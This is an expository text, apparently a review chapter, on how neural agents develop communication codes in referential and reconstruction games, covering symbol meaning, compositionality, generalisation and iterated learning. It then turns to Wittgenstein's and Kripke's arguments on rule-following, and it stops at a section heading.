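It is still reasonable to expect efficient colour words to be useful. Words that let a receiver reconstruct a colour fairly well should help with many tasks that depend on colour, just as "left half" and "right half" help with more than driving straight. This holds as long as the same things count as similar in those tasks, which was not true of the choice between eating and leaving a fruit.

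More efficient categories can also be worse at capturing meaning. In a comparison that wasn't limited to colour, *From Tokens to Thoughts* found that language models broadly agree with people about category boundaries and compress information closer to the optimum than people do, but miss finer distinctions of meaning. People's categories were less efficient because they kept context-dependent nuances.

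## What neural agents' symbols refer to

A word that separates two colour chips almost certainly describes their colour, since they differ in nothing else. But a symbol that separates two photographs could depend on what they show, or on their brightness, texture, background or any of thousands of smaller details. Early experimenters hoped that agents would name the objects in the pictures, and at first the agents seemed to do so.

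### The first experiment with photographs

In the two-photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the pictures showed 463 kinds of thing, which fell into 20 broader categories such as mammals and weapons. The two pictures in a round always showed different kinds of thing. A network already trained to recognise objects converted each photograph from raw pixels into a long list of numbers, and each agent learned its own way of processing that list.

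To find out what the symbols referred to, the researchers grouped each kind of thing under the symbol that the sender used most often for it. They then measured the code's purity, which is the share of things, over all symbols, that belong to the most common broad category under their symbol. If symbol 3 covered bayonets, guns, swords and cows, for example, three of the four would fit the majority category, weapons. One sender design used up to 58 symbols and reached a purity of 46 per cent, 27 percentage points above what random assignment would give. The design that used only two symbols reached about 20 per cent, and its symbols seemed to separate living from non-living things.

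In a second version of the game, the agents saw different pictures of the same kinds of thing. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so they could not rely on the details of one photograph. They still won at least 92 per cent of rounds. In the most comparable runs with 100 symbols, purity rose from 41 to 45 per cent. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general conceptual properties of the objects rather than low-level visual ones.

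The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Although the figure rose from 41 to 45 per cent, its margin over chance fell slightly, from 23 points to 21. (With ten symbols the margin rose from 17 points to 19.) The two-symbol senders also can't have been just naming living and non-living things. Two random pictures would show one of each at most about half the time. In the other rounds the symbol would fit both pictures and the receiver would have to guess, so the agents would win at most about 75 per cent of rounds. They won 99 per cent, so their symbols must have depended on both pictures. A rule like "the more animal-like of the two" would explain both the success and the pattern, but so would any other comparison that correlates with being alive.

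### Agents that agree with each other but not with the pictures

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of the game using the better sender design. They ran each version 100 times from different random starting weights and examined how the trained agents represented the pictures internally.

An agent's representation of a picture is the list of numbers that the picture produces in one of the agent's layers. It makes no sense to compare the sender's numbers with the receiver's directly, because the two networks may arrange the same information differently. But one can compare which pictures each agent represents as alike. Let $r_S(x)$ and $r_R(x)$ be the sender's and receiver's representations of picture $x$. For every pair of pictures, the method calculates a similarity within each agent:

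$$s_S(x,y)=\cos\big(r_S(x),r_S(y)\big)\qquad s_R(x,y)=\cos\big(r_R(x),r_R(y)\big)$$

The alignment score is the rank correlation between these two sets of similarities. It is 1 if both agents rank all the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The same method can compare either agent with the input.

The input came from a network trained to recognise objects, so pictures of the same kind of thing already had fairly similar representations. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore expected the agents' own representations to become more similar both to each other and to the input as the agents learned, but they became more similar only to each other.

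| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same pictures, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different pictures, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different pictures, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-picture game, the few pairs of agents that failed stayed closer to the input than those that succeeded. Some individual changes were bizarre. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, but −0.27 in the sender and −0.59 in the receiver. A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input, but 0.94 in the sender and 0.95 in the receiver.

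Training made pictures of the same kind of thing less alike inside the agents. On a standardised scale, their average similarity fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the sender, or to 1.07 in the different-picture game. This is evidence against a fairly innocent explanation for some of the drift, which is that training might erase the differences among dogs because the agents never have to tell one dog from another.

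Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the trained agents random noise instead of photographs. The table shows the percentage of rounds they won; guessing would win 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different pictures | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The agents had trained only on photographs, but they could also communicate about noise, which depicts nothing. Those trained on different pictures did better on noise than on the task they had trained for.

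### Winning by comparison

A code that only compares the two inputs, for example by brightness, would explain these results. If each network computes some number from each input, the symbols can mean "higher" and "lower". This works as well for noise as for dogs and telephones, because two inputs almost always differ in any such number. This code is possible because the sender sees both inputs and there are only two candidates.

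To test whether the sender was comparing the two inputs, Bouchacourt and Baroni presented each of 1,000 noise pairs twice, once with each member as the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs, as expected if it depends on a comparison that the swap reverses. A sender with a fixed name for each input would also usually change its symbol, because the target is a different input. But with 100 symbols, two random inputs would share a name at least 1 per cent of the time, and more often if the sender used some symbols more than others. The result therefore favours comparison, but not strongly. A sharper test would change only the non-target input, which would often reverse a comparison but should not change a fixed name.

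The agents' success on noise shows that their code can work without objects, but it doesn't prove that objects play no part when the agents see photographs. A network that detects dogs still produces some number when its input is noise, and two agents with matching dog detectors could compare those numbers. The avocados and the telephone are better evidence that the agents had lost much of the information about objects in their input.

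### Removing the shared details

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) repeated the noise test in a game that rules out this kind of comparison. The sender saw only the target, the receiver chose among 128 pictures, and the agents learned to process images from raw pixels. Guessing would win 0.8 per cent of rounds, but the agents still won 43 per cent on noise, and 85 per cent if they shared one visual network.

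Since the sender couldn't compare the target with anything, its symbols must have depended on low-level details of the target. Dessì and colleagues suggest that these were particular pixel intensities. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) calls such a code a hashing scheme. In computing, a hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that can identify the file without describing it. Hiding the distractors from the sender doesn't prevent hashing, because both agents still receive exactly the same picture and can rely on details that mean nothing to a person.

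Dessì and colleagues removed these shared details during training by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring the sender's and receiver's copies of each picture separately. The last column of the table shows how much a symbol reveals about the human label of the target, from 0 for nothing to 1 for a perfect match.

| Training pictures | Visual networks | New photographs (% won) | New categories (% won) | Noise (% won) | Match with human labels |
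|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Separate | 91.2 | 90.8 | 43.4 | 0.50 |
| Unaltered | Shared | 92.8 | 92.7 | 84.7 | Not above chance |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5 | 72.0 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2 | 73.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

Agents that had trained on altered pictures fell to chance on noise, even though both agents received the same unaltered noise in the test. They also won fewer rounds on photographs. If success were the only measure, the best agents would be those whose symbols had no detectable relation to human categories. The agents in the first row could communicate about noise, yet their symbols matched human labels fairly well, so the noise test can't classify a code by itself.

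With altered pictures, some of the most common symbols covered birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. English has no single word for any of these categories, but a person can see what the members of each have in common. The symbols also worked for kinds of things missing from training, since a new kind of bird may also sit on a branch.

It is less clear that communication is the cause. Dessì and colleagues compared the agents with SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of the same picture without sending symbols. When they grouped SimCLR's representations with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched human labels about as well as the agents' symbols did (0.59 against 0.58). Most of the benefit probably comes from having to recognise a picture despite the alterations. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* found that adding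 random noise to the sender's picture didn't make messages more meaningful, but stronger alterations to both agents' pictures did. By choosing the alterations, researchers also decide what the agents should ignore, so agents trained on randomly recoloured pictures, for example, are unlikely to develop good colour words.

### Keeping the agents close to the input

The drift that Bouchacourt and Baroni found also occurs with a much newer vision network. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2 and a sender that saw only the target. They drew the distractors from the target's own category, which should make details of the objects more useful. The agents' representations again became more like each other and less like the input.

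Kouwenhoven and colleagues name eight papers from 2018 to 2022 that reported results from referential games without taking this problem into account. One of them, *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), did compare senders with receivers. Near the layers where messages are produced and read, their alignment was between 0.62 and 0.85 when communication succeeded and 0.15 when it failed. But agents agree with each other whether or not they have kept track of the objects, so their agreement is little evidence of what the symbols refer to.

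As a remedy, Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

$$(1-\rho_{SR})+(1-\rho_{SI})+(1-\rho_{RI})$$

The $\rho$ terms are alignment scores between sender and receiver, sender and input, and receiver and input. The penalty prevented the drift without reducing success. It did not help the agents with pairs of pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. An agent can evidently stay close to its input and still fail to convey how the objects in it are related. The penalty also uses each agent's internal state to train the other, which human speakers can't do.

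Lazaridou and colleagues had taken a more direct approach, in which the sender alternated between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of 100 kinds of thing. Purity rose to 70 per cent, and when the target was one of the 100 things, the sender used its ordinary name 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. In a follow-up with other pictures, most of which showed none of the 100 things, people who saw the sender's word chose the right picture from a pair 68 per cent of the time. All ten people who saw the word "dolphin" correctly chose a picture of a stretch of sea. This training ties the symbols to objects, but people supplied the names, so the results aren't evidence that agents would find such meanings by themselves.

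The original paper's conclusion that the game by itself leads agents to name general properties of objects therefore hasn't held up for that game. The replication still holds for the game, but it doesn't show that neural agents can never do better, since altering the pictures was enough to stop them from succeeding on noise.

### Conveying what a set has in common

Researchers can also change what the sender has to convey. In *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2025) used a type of game that Mu and Goodman developed in 2021. The sender sees ten targets and ten distractors. The receiver sees a different set of twenty objects, chosen in the same way, and has to sort them into targets and distractors.

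If the sender's targets are circles of various colours and sizes, and none of the distractors is a circle, the message has to convey "circle" or something equivalent. As in other games with several targets, a name for one object is not enough. The higher-or-lower trick works only if the number separates all the targets from all the distractors in both agents' sets, and a number that does this reliably reflects what the targets have in common.

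The targets ranged from specific, such as small blue circles, to general, such as circles of any kind. The researchers left one level out of training and tested the agents on it. Agents that had never seen the most specific level sorted 82 to 96 per cent of its objects correctly, depending on the number of attributes and values. Agents that had never seen the most general level managed 63 to 84 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

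Kobrock and colleagues attribute the second result to the distractors. A sender that has only had to describe small blue circles can still develop a message for circles in general, because conveying "circle" is enough to distinguish small blue circles from large red squares. As the researchers expected, senders reused such messages for the general level.

This makes the set game a better test of categories than choosing between two photographs. It also means that the message for the same targets can change with the other objects shown, much as a person might call one object "the circle" or "the small blue one". During training, the match between messages and sets of targets was between 0.77 and 0.95, where 1 means exactly one message for each set. However, the objects were lists of features, so the agents had to work out which features mattered but didn't have to discover features such as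 shape from pictures.

### Does the game change what agents perceive?

In the experiments with photographs, playing the game changed the agents' representations for the worse. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) studied such changes in a more controlled setting in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*. They used pictures of 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The agents saw different pictures of the target, for instance one of a tiny red cube in front of a yellow wall and one of the same cube in front of a green wall.

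Before the game, each agent's vision network learned to classify the 64 objects. Ohmer and colleagues biased some networks towards colour by changing the training targets. For a tiny red cylinder, they put 40 per cent of the weight on the right answer and spread the rest evenly over the other 15 red objects, so the network learned to represent red objects as similar. They created biases towards size and shape in the same way.

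The biases carried over into the messages. When both agents were biased towards the same attribute, their messages removed on average 87 per cent of the uncertainty about that attribute, but only 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the others. Agents with unmodified networks communicated mostly about colour. The researchers suspect this is because digital images already come as separate red, green and blue values. A preference for colour in agents' codes may therefore reflect the image format more than anything about communication.

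To test whether communication also affects vision, Ohmer and colleagues let the vision networks keep learning during the game. An ordinary receiver whose partner communicated mostly about shape learned to represent shape better. Alignment between the receiver's representations and the objects' three attributes rose from 0.44 to an average of 0.52 when the receiver learned an existing code, and to 0.54 when both agents developed one together.

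These agents also kept practising the classification task. Without it, their representations still shifted towards whatever the messages were about, but they no longer improved overall. The game strengthened the distinctions that helped the agents win, and the second task kept the other distinctions from fading. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had no second task, which may partly explain why their representations moved so far from the input. Ohmer and colleagues think their results probably overestimate the effect of language on human vision, because people use their eyes for much more than classifying and talking.

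### New words for agents with fixed vision

*Lexical Consensus* examines agents whose perception can't change, because their representations come from a fixed network, DINOv2. The agents receive invented words, such as "slithy", with five example pictures for each, and must then choose among three words for each new picture. Some words stand for one ordinary category, such as frogs, while others cover two categories that the network represents as more or less alike.

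| What the word covers | Pictures named correctly |
|---|---|
| One category | 94% |
| Two similar categories | 85% |
| Two moderately different categories | 65% |
| Two very different categories | 53% |
| (Guessing) | 33% |

Part of the first drop may occur simply because two categories have to share five examples. This can't explain the fall from 85 to 53 per cent, where every word covers two categories. The pattern was almost the same whether agents averaged the examples into a prototype, remembered them individually or used a standard linear classifier.

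The result could be close to circular, since the same network defined "similar" and supplied the representations. A further experiment therefore took 100 pairs from a larger set of categories and also measured how closely related each pair was in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Agents named about 88 per cent of pictures correctly when the network represented the two categories similarly and about 82 per cent when it didn't. Whether the categories were related in meaning made almost no difference. Many human words, such as "weapon" and "toy", group things by their use. Agents that depend on appearance would probably find such words hard to learn from a few pictures.

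When several agents in *Lexical Consensus* learned the words from different examples, they agreed unanimously on 93 per cent of pictures without any feedback from one another. Feedback raised this to 98 per cent but barely changed their internal representations. Even when the agents had an adjustable layer on top of their fixed vision network, feedback based on the group's consensus left them further apart than random feedback did. Their agreement came mostly from sharing the vision network, so most of the alignment was in place before they learned their first word. Steels and Belpaeme's agents, by contrast, needed to communicate to bring their colour categories into line.

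## Generalisation to new objects and combinations

The easiest test of generalisation uses new examples of a kind of object the agents were trained on, such as new pictures of frogs. Many agents pass it, including some that communicate almost as well about random noise as about pictures.

A harder test uses new combinations of known features, such as a blue square when training included other blue objects and other squares. Researchers call success on this test systematic generalisation.

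The task can also become harder. Agents trained on pictures of one object may get pictures of two, or distractors that look much more like the target. Their old messages may then convey too little to identify the target, even if every object and feature is familiar.

### Two codes for four objects

Researchers usually expect agents to handle new combinations if their code is compositional. In a compositional code, the meanings of a message's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. Here are two codes that use messages of two symbols:

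| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 00 | 00 |
| Red square | 01 | 11 |
| Blue circle | 10 | 01 |
| Blue square | 11 | 10 |

Agents using either code win every round, because each object has its own message. In code A, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In code B, the first symbol gives the shape, and the meaning of the second depends on that shape. A 0 in second place means red for circles and blue for squares.

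The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, the correlation between how far apart two meanings are and how far apart their messages are. The distance between two meanings is typically the number of features that differ. The distance between two messages is the smallest number of single-symbol changes, insertions or deletions needed to turn one into the other.

| Pair of objects | Features that differ | Distance in A | Distance in B |
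|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The distances in code A match the differences in features exactly, so A scores 1. For code B, each column has a mean of 4/3. Multiplying the two deviations from the mean for each pair and adding up the products gives −2/3. The squared deviations add up to 4/3 in each column, so the correlation is

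$$\frac{-2/3}{\sqrt{4/3}\,\sqrt{4/3}}=-0.5$$

(Researchers use a rank correlation, which gives the same result here.)

Of the 24 possible codes for these objects, 8 score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5. With ten colours, ten shapes and messages of two symbols from a vocabulary of ten, only about one code in $10^{144}$ uses one position for colour and the other for shape. Agents earn the same reward with any of these codes, so if they end up with a compositional one, something other than the reward for winning must have made it more likely.

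### Holding out the blue square

Suppose the agents never meet the blue square in training. With code A, they have learned that messages for blue objects start with 1 and messages for squares end with 1, so the sender can use 11 for the blue square. The receiver has never received 11, but can decode it by the same rules.

With code B, the agents have learned 00 for a red circle, 01 for a blue circle and 11 for a red square. Going from the red circle to the blue one changed the second symbol to 1. If the sender makes the same change to the red square's message to describe a blue square, it gets 11 again, and the receiver chooses the red square. The sender could instead work out that 10 is the only message left, but elimination stops working when many objects are missing from training.

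This difference depends on which features the agents perceive. Imagine a feature called "tork" that red squares and blue circles have and the other two objects lack. For an agent that perceived shape and torkness, code B would be perfectly compositional, and 10 would be the obvious message for a square that isn't tork. Bailey and colleagues quote a similar point by Kuciński and others, who hold that compositionality should be defined together with the features to which it applies. Agents that receive feature lists with a slot for colour have been steered away from tork in advance. (What would make one extension of a code correct and another a mistake is a further question.)

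Topographic similarity also penalises synonyms and free word order, which are common in human languages. "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound" mean nearly the same, but it takes many edits to turn one into the other. The compositionality in these experiments is also very simple, since a red square is just something that is both red and square. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts but different meanings, and success with blue squares doesn't show that agents could handle such a pair.

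### Small vocabularies and large worlds

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) found in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that agents avoided compositional codes whenever they had an alternative. In their game, one agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. The other agent had to identify two of these features by exchanging single symbols with the first over two rounds. The agents trained on 80 per cent of the 64 objects and made no errors on those.

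When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and named the object with a pair of symbols. On unseen objects, the questioner got both features right only 25.6 per cent of the time. With 3 symbols for the questioner and 12 for the answerer, success rose to 38.5 per cent, but the answerer's second symbol still had no meaning apart from the first. The researchers then cut the answerer's vocabulary to 4 symbols and erased its memory after each round, so its second answer couldn't depend on its first. The questioner now asked for one feature at a time, the answerer gave that feature's value, and success on unseen objects reached 74.4 per cent.

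The last step changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The test set also had only about 13 objects.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* that such worlds are too small. Their agents played a reconstruction game with objects that had two to four features, each with up to 100 possible values. After training on 90 per cent of the combinations, the agents handled the rest almost perfectly when there were enough possible objects, without any special restrictions. This held even when the number of training examples stayed the same. Generalisation depended on each value appearing alongside many different values of the other features.

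The more surprising result was that compositional codes did not generalise better. Besides topographic similarity, the researchers measured positional disentanglement, which is high if each position in a message carries information about one feature only:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the message, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and $a_1^j$ and $a_2^j$ are the features it carries the most and second most information about. $I$ is the information the symbol carries about a feature, and $H(s_j)$ is how much the symbol varies. Code A scores 1, and Code B scores 0.5 because its second symbol on its own gives neither colour nor shape.

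Only 4 of 141 settings had a statistically significant correlation between generalisation and any of three measures of compositionality, about as many as chance alone would produce. But most settings had ten runs, so only a very strong correlation could have been significant. Better evidence comes from a setting with many successful runs, where codes that handled more than 98 per cent of new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

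One of these codes shows how agents can succeed without a fully compositional system. Its messages had three symbols for two features. The third symbol identified the first feature 89 per cent of the time, and the second symbol identified the second feature 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol was informative about both features and resolved the remaining ambiguities. This code is close to compositional, which helps explain its success, but other successful codes were much harder to interpret.

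Compositionality did matter when Chaabouni and colleagues paired a fixed, trained sender with a new, untrained receiver. The correlation between topographic similarity and the receiver's learning speed was 0.87, but it fell to 0.35 for receivers with a quite different network design. Kharitonov and Baroni used hand-crafted codes to reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020). The two results are compatible if the compositional codes that agents develop are usually easier to learn, but equally easy non-compositional codes can be constructed.

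### When the receiver memorises

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, explain why agents that play perfectly in training can fail on new objects. They show that the agents' loss, the error that training tries to reduce, has two parts. In a reconstruction game it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\,D_{KL}\big(\rho^*(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

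The information part is the uncertainty about the object $X$ that remains after an ideal receiver, $\rho^*$, gets the message $M$. This receiver interprets messages exactly as the sender uses them. The co-adaptation part measures how far the actual receiver, $\rho$, is from $\rho^*$.

Suppose a sender uses the same message for red circles and red squares, which are equally common. An ideal receiver would give each a probability of 1/2, so the information part for this message is 1 bit. If the actual receiver gives them 3/4 and 1/4, co-adaptation adds about 0.21 bits. More training can remove the 0.21 bits by improving the receiver, but only the sender can remove the 1 bit, by using a different message for each shape.

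The agents of Rita and colleagues had a harder test than those of Chaabouni and colleagues. They trained on only 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six features that could take ten values. The information part fell almost to zero for new objects as well as old ones, so the sender was giving new objects distinct messages. The co-adaptation part kept falling for the training objects but rose for new ones, so the receiver had overfitted to the training objects and had trouble interpreting messages about others.

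A receiver that memorises the messages for the training objects also makes the sender's code worse, because the sender then gains nothing by making its messages more systematic. But the sender does need some pressure to be understood. Removing the co-adaptation part of its objective lowered generalisation by 15 percentage points.

Their most effective remedy was to replace the receiver with an untrained one after every update to the sender. Each new receiver learned the current code, and its training stopped before it started to memorise. The share of features that a new receiver could reconstruct for new objects rose from 58 to 95 per cent, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to about 0.4. If errors on the six features were independent, the share of objects with every feature right would have risen from about 4 to 74 per cent. Common ways of discouraging memorisation in neural networks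 also helped, and the best combination raised the share of features reconstructed to 87 per cent.

In these experiments, unlike the earlier ones, more compositional codes did generalise better. Rita and colleagues suggest that ordinary training hides this relationship because it produces only a narrow range of overfitted codes. Another likely reason for the difference is that they measured generalisation with new receivers. A receiver trained alongside the sender can adapt to a messy code, whereas a new one has to learn it from examples. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that new receivers did better on new combinations when the code was more compositional, with a correlation of 0.79.

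When the agents worked with photographs, replacing the receivers still helped. Agents trained on a hundredth of a collection of faces improved from 39 to 69 per cent on new pictures. But this improvement no longer went with higher topographic similarity, perhaps because the measure depends on a good account of which pictures have similar meanings.

### Replacing the learners

Human languages also have to pass to new learners, and researchers on language evolution have long suspected that this makes them more compositional. Simulations of the process, known as iterated learning, typically run as follows:

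1. Two agents play until they have a working code.
2. The program records the sender's messages for some of the objects.
3. A new pair with random weights learns from this record for a limited time.
4. The new pair plays the game and changes the code where it fails.
5. Its messages become the record for the next pair.

If a pair uses code B and the record leaves out the blue square, the new sender may well send 11 for a blue square, as described above, and the new receiver will choose the red square. The pair then has to give the two objects different messages. If it moves the blue square to 10, it returns to code B. If it moves the red square to 10, the code becomes 00 for the red circle, 10 for the red square, 01 for the blue circle and 11 for the blue square. The first symbol then gives the shape and the second gives the colour. Later learners can work out the message for any one object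 from the other three, so this code can be passed on whichever object is missing. Codes like B keep breaking down in transmission until the agents happen on one that survives.

In the simpler version, only the receiver starts again. The sender keeps its code, but its success drops because the new receiver understands nothing. The receiver learns messages that fit a pattern first, because it can use other messages to interpret them. The sender therefore earns rewards for these messages earlier, and its code shifts towards patterns that are easy to learn. In the most extreme version, Rita and colleagues replaced the receiver at every step.

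Bailey and colleagues review several variants. Li and Bowling found that replacing all the receivers in a population at once worked best, and Yi and colleagues got better results by replacing senders too. Results are less consistent outside simple settings. In games with images, Perkins found that iterated learning raised topographic similarity, but that success on held-out combinations sometimes fell.

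### What the May 2026 survey concludes

The same survey calls having fewer symbols than meanings "clearly necessary" for compositionality. This is almost true by definition, since agents that can give every meaning its own symbol don't need to reuse any. But it is far from sufficient. Rita and colleagues' agents had ten symbols for a million objects, and with ordinary training their topographic similarity was still only 0.22.

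A small vocabulary is different from a narrow channel, which allows few possible messages. In Chaabouni and colleagues' large worlds, agents learned successfully only if there were more possible messages than objects, on average at least 5.9 times as many. The survey uses a similar distinction to reconcile two studies that rewarded agents for using fewer symbols. The reward helped in one study and hurt in the other, probably because the second study also penalised long messages.

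To improve generalisation, Bailey and colleagues most emphasise discouraging receivers from memorising, especially by replacing the receivers. It also helps if the two agents see the object differently, or if the sender has to describe a set of objects. Korbak and colleagues used a more direct method, training a receiver with one sender that communicated only about colour and another that communicated only about shape. A new sender then had to convey both to this receiver, and learned to combine the two existing codes.

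This evidence comes from small experiments. Most senders have fewer than 5.6 million parameters, the size of a vision model made to run on phones. Of the 26 studies that measured topographic similarity, 11 gave their senders only feature lists, and another 11 used images generated from a few known features. The survey repeats a warning that methods which work in such settings may fail or even do harm in realistic ones. Rita and colleagues' experiment with photographs is a mild example, since replacing receivers still improved generalisation but the link with compositionality disappeared.

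### Harder tasks

Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, tested agents on pictures that need more detailed descriptions than any in training. For example, "red square" identifies a picture of one object, but it can't distinguish a red square with a blue circle from a red square with a green triangle. The table shows results for senders trained by REINFORCE. In every test the receiver chose among 100 pictures, so random guessing would succeed in 1 per cent of rounds.

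| Pictures | What made the test harder | Ordinary test (% won) | Harder test (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Two digits instead of one | 86.9 | 25.7 |
| Coloured shapes | Two objects instead of one | 86.5 | 45.5 |
| Photographs from ImageNet | Distractors of the same kind as the target | 85.8 | 30.9 |
| Scenes from COCO | Distractors similar to the target | 88.8 | 42.9 |

With the other two training methods, success also fell by about half or more in most cases. Allowing longer messages didn't solve the problem, because the senders had never learned to put anything useful in the extra positions.

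Samiei and colleagues recovered part of the loss by letting the sender check its messages before sending them. Their sender first learns to communicate with itself, so it can interpret its own messages. In harder cases, it adjusts the part of its network that produces messages until its own interpretation picks out the target. This raised success with the coloured shapes about 10 percentage points above the REINFORCE level, and with the digits the gain over other methods reached 35 points. In the main version, the sender sees the distractors and gets extra computation, unlike the other senders. The agents did better because the sender could revise its use of the code for each case, as people do when they realise that "the dog" won't be clear enough, so the improvement doesn't mean that the original code was adequate.

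Numbers are a demanding test of generalisation because there is always a larger one. In *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026), a sender described pictures of objects, some arranged in rows and columns, using at most eight characters from a set of eight. After free practice, players met new objects and larger numbers, first with feedback and then without. Ten pairs of people played, as did five versions of neural networks with no training in language or mathematics. The table shows the results without feedback.

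| Questions | Human pairs (% right) | Networks, lowest to highest (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 57–72 |
| With a new object | 84 | 44–58 |
| With a new number | 73 | 39–69 |
| With both | 69 | 23–62 |

The networks chose among four pictures, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and some networks did no better than that when both the object and the number were new. The scores in the last row are all multiples of 1/13, which suggests that there were only 13 such questions and that small differences mean little. The comparison with people is also unequal, because the people already knew how to count, at least one in each pair had a technical background, and the eight characters included 0, 1, 2, + and *. They adapted a number system to a new notation, whereas the networks would have had to invent one. Cooper and Cooper report that some pairs also prepared codes for objects they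 hadn't yet met, which nothing in the networks' training encouraged.

### Using the agents' messages to train language models

Researchers can also test transfer outside the game by training a language model first on messages between agents, then on human language, and checking whether the first stage helped. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) collects 73 sets of such messages, 38 of them from games in which one agent guides another to a place. Boldt and Mortensen had earlier proposed, in a benchmark called XferBench, to measure how human-like a code is by how much it helps in this way, but they lacked a representative collection of codes to compare.

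This kind of usefulness differs from generalisation in the game. The language model receives only sequences of symbols, without the objects they describe, so it can learn which symbols tend to occur together but not what they refer to. If the four coloured shapes are equally common, codes A and B both produce 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. A model would therefore learn the same thing from either code, although only one has a message ready for the blue square.

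## Correct use, rule-following and private language

When researchers test agents on a blue square that they left out of training, they record a failure if the receiver chooses something else. This shows that the agents didn't coordinate, but not that either agent misused a signal. An agent can misuse the signal only if there was already a right way to apply it to a blue square before any agent had done so. In his remarks on rules, Wittgenstein asks what could make an application right in advance.

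### The pupil who goes on differently

In §185 Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue a series when given the order "+2". His teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and when the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he got all of those right. He understands the order as most people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on".

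The teacher will want to say that he meant the pupil to write 1002. But he needn't have thought of that step when he gave the order, and he certainly didn't think of all the other steps (§§186–187). Wittgenstein allows that the teacher meant it, and compares this to a man's claim that he would have jumped into the water if someone had fallen in, which can be true even if he never thought about jumping.

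People also say that a formula determines the steps. Sometimes this only means that their training leads them all to write the same number at the same point (§189). Other people might react differently to the same training, and Wittgenstein asks who would then be right (§206).

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument out of these remarks in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*) rather than as a faithful commentary.

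Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always used "+" for a different function, quaddition:

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5 in order to keep using the sign as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic isn't exploiting a bad memory. He lets her know every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, and challenges her to find one that rules out quaddition. The argument then runs:

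1. If she meant addition, some fact made this so, and that fact must make 125 the right answer.
2. Her past calculations don't, because they fit both functions.
3. An instruction in her head, such as "count the two groups together", doesn't either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as he reinterpreted "+".
4. Her dispositions don't, because they run out for very large numbers, include her tendencies to make mistakes, and concern what she will answer and not what she should.
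5. Nothing else does better, including a mental image, a special feeling of meaning addition, or the greater simplicity of addition.
6. So there is no fact that she meant addition.

The same argument would apply to any other word. Kripke called the result "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way to accept the premises. Most of his critics reject the fourth or fifth premise.

### Two receivers with the same past

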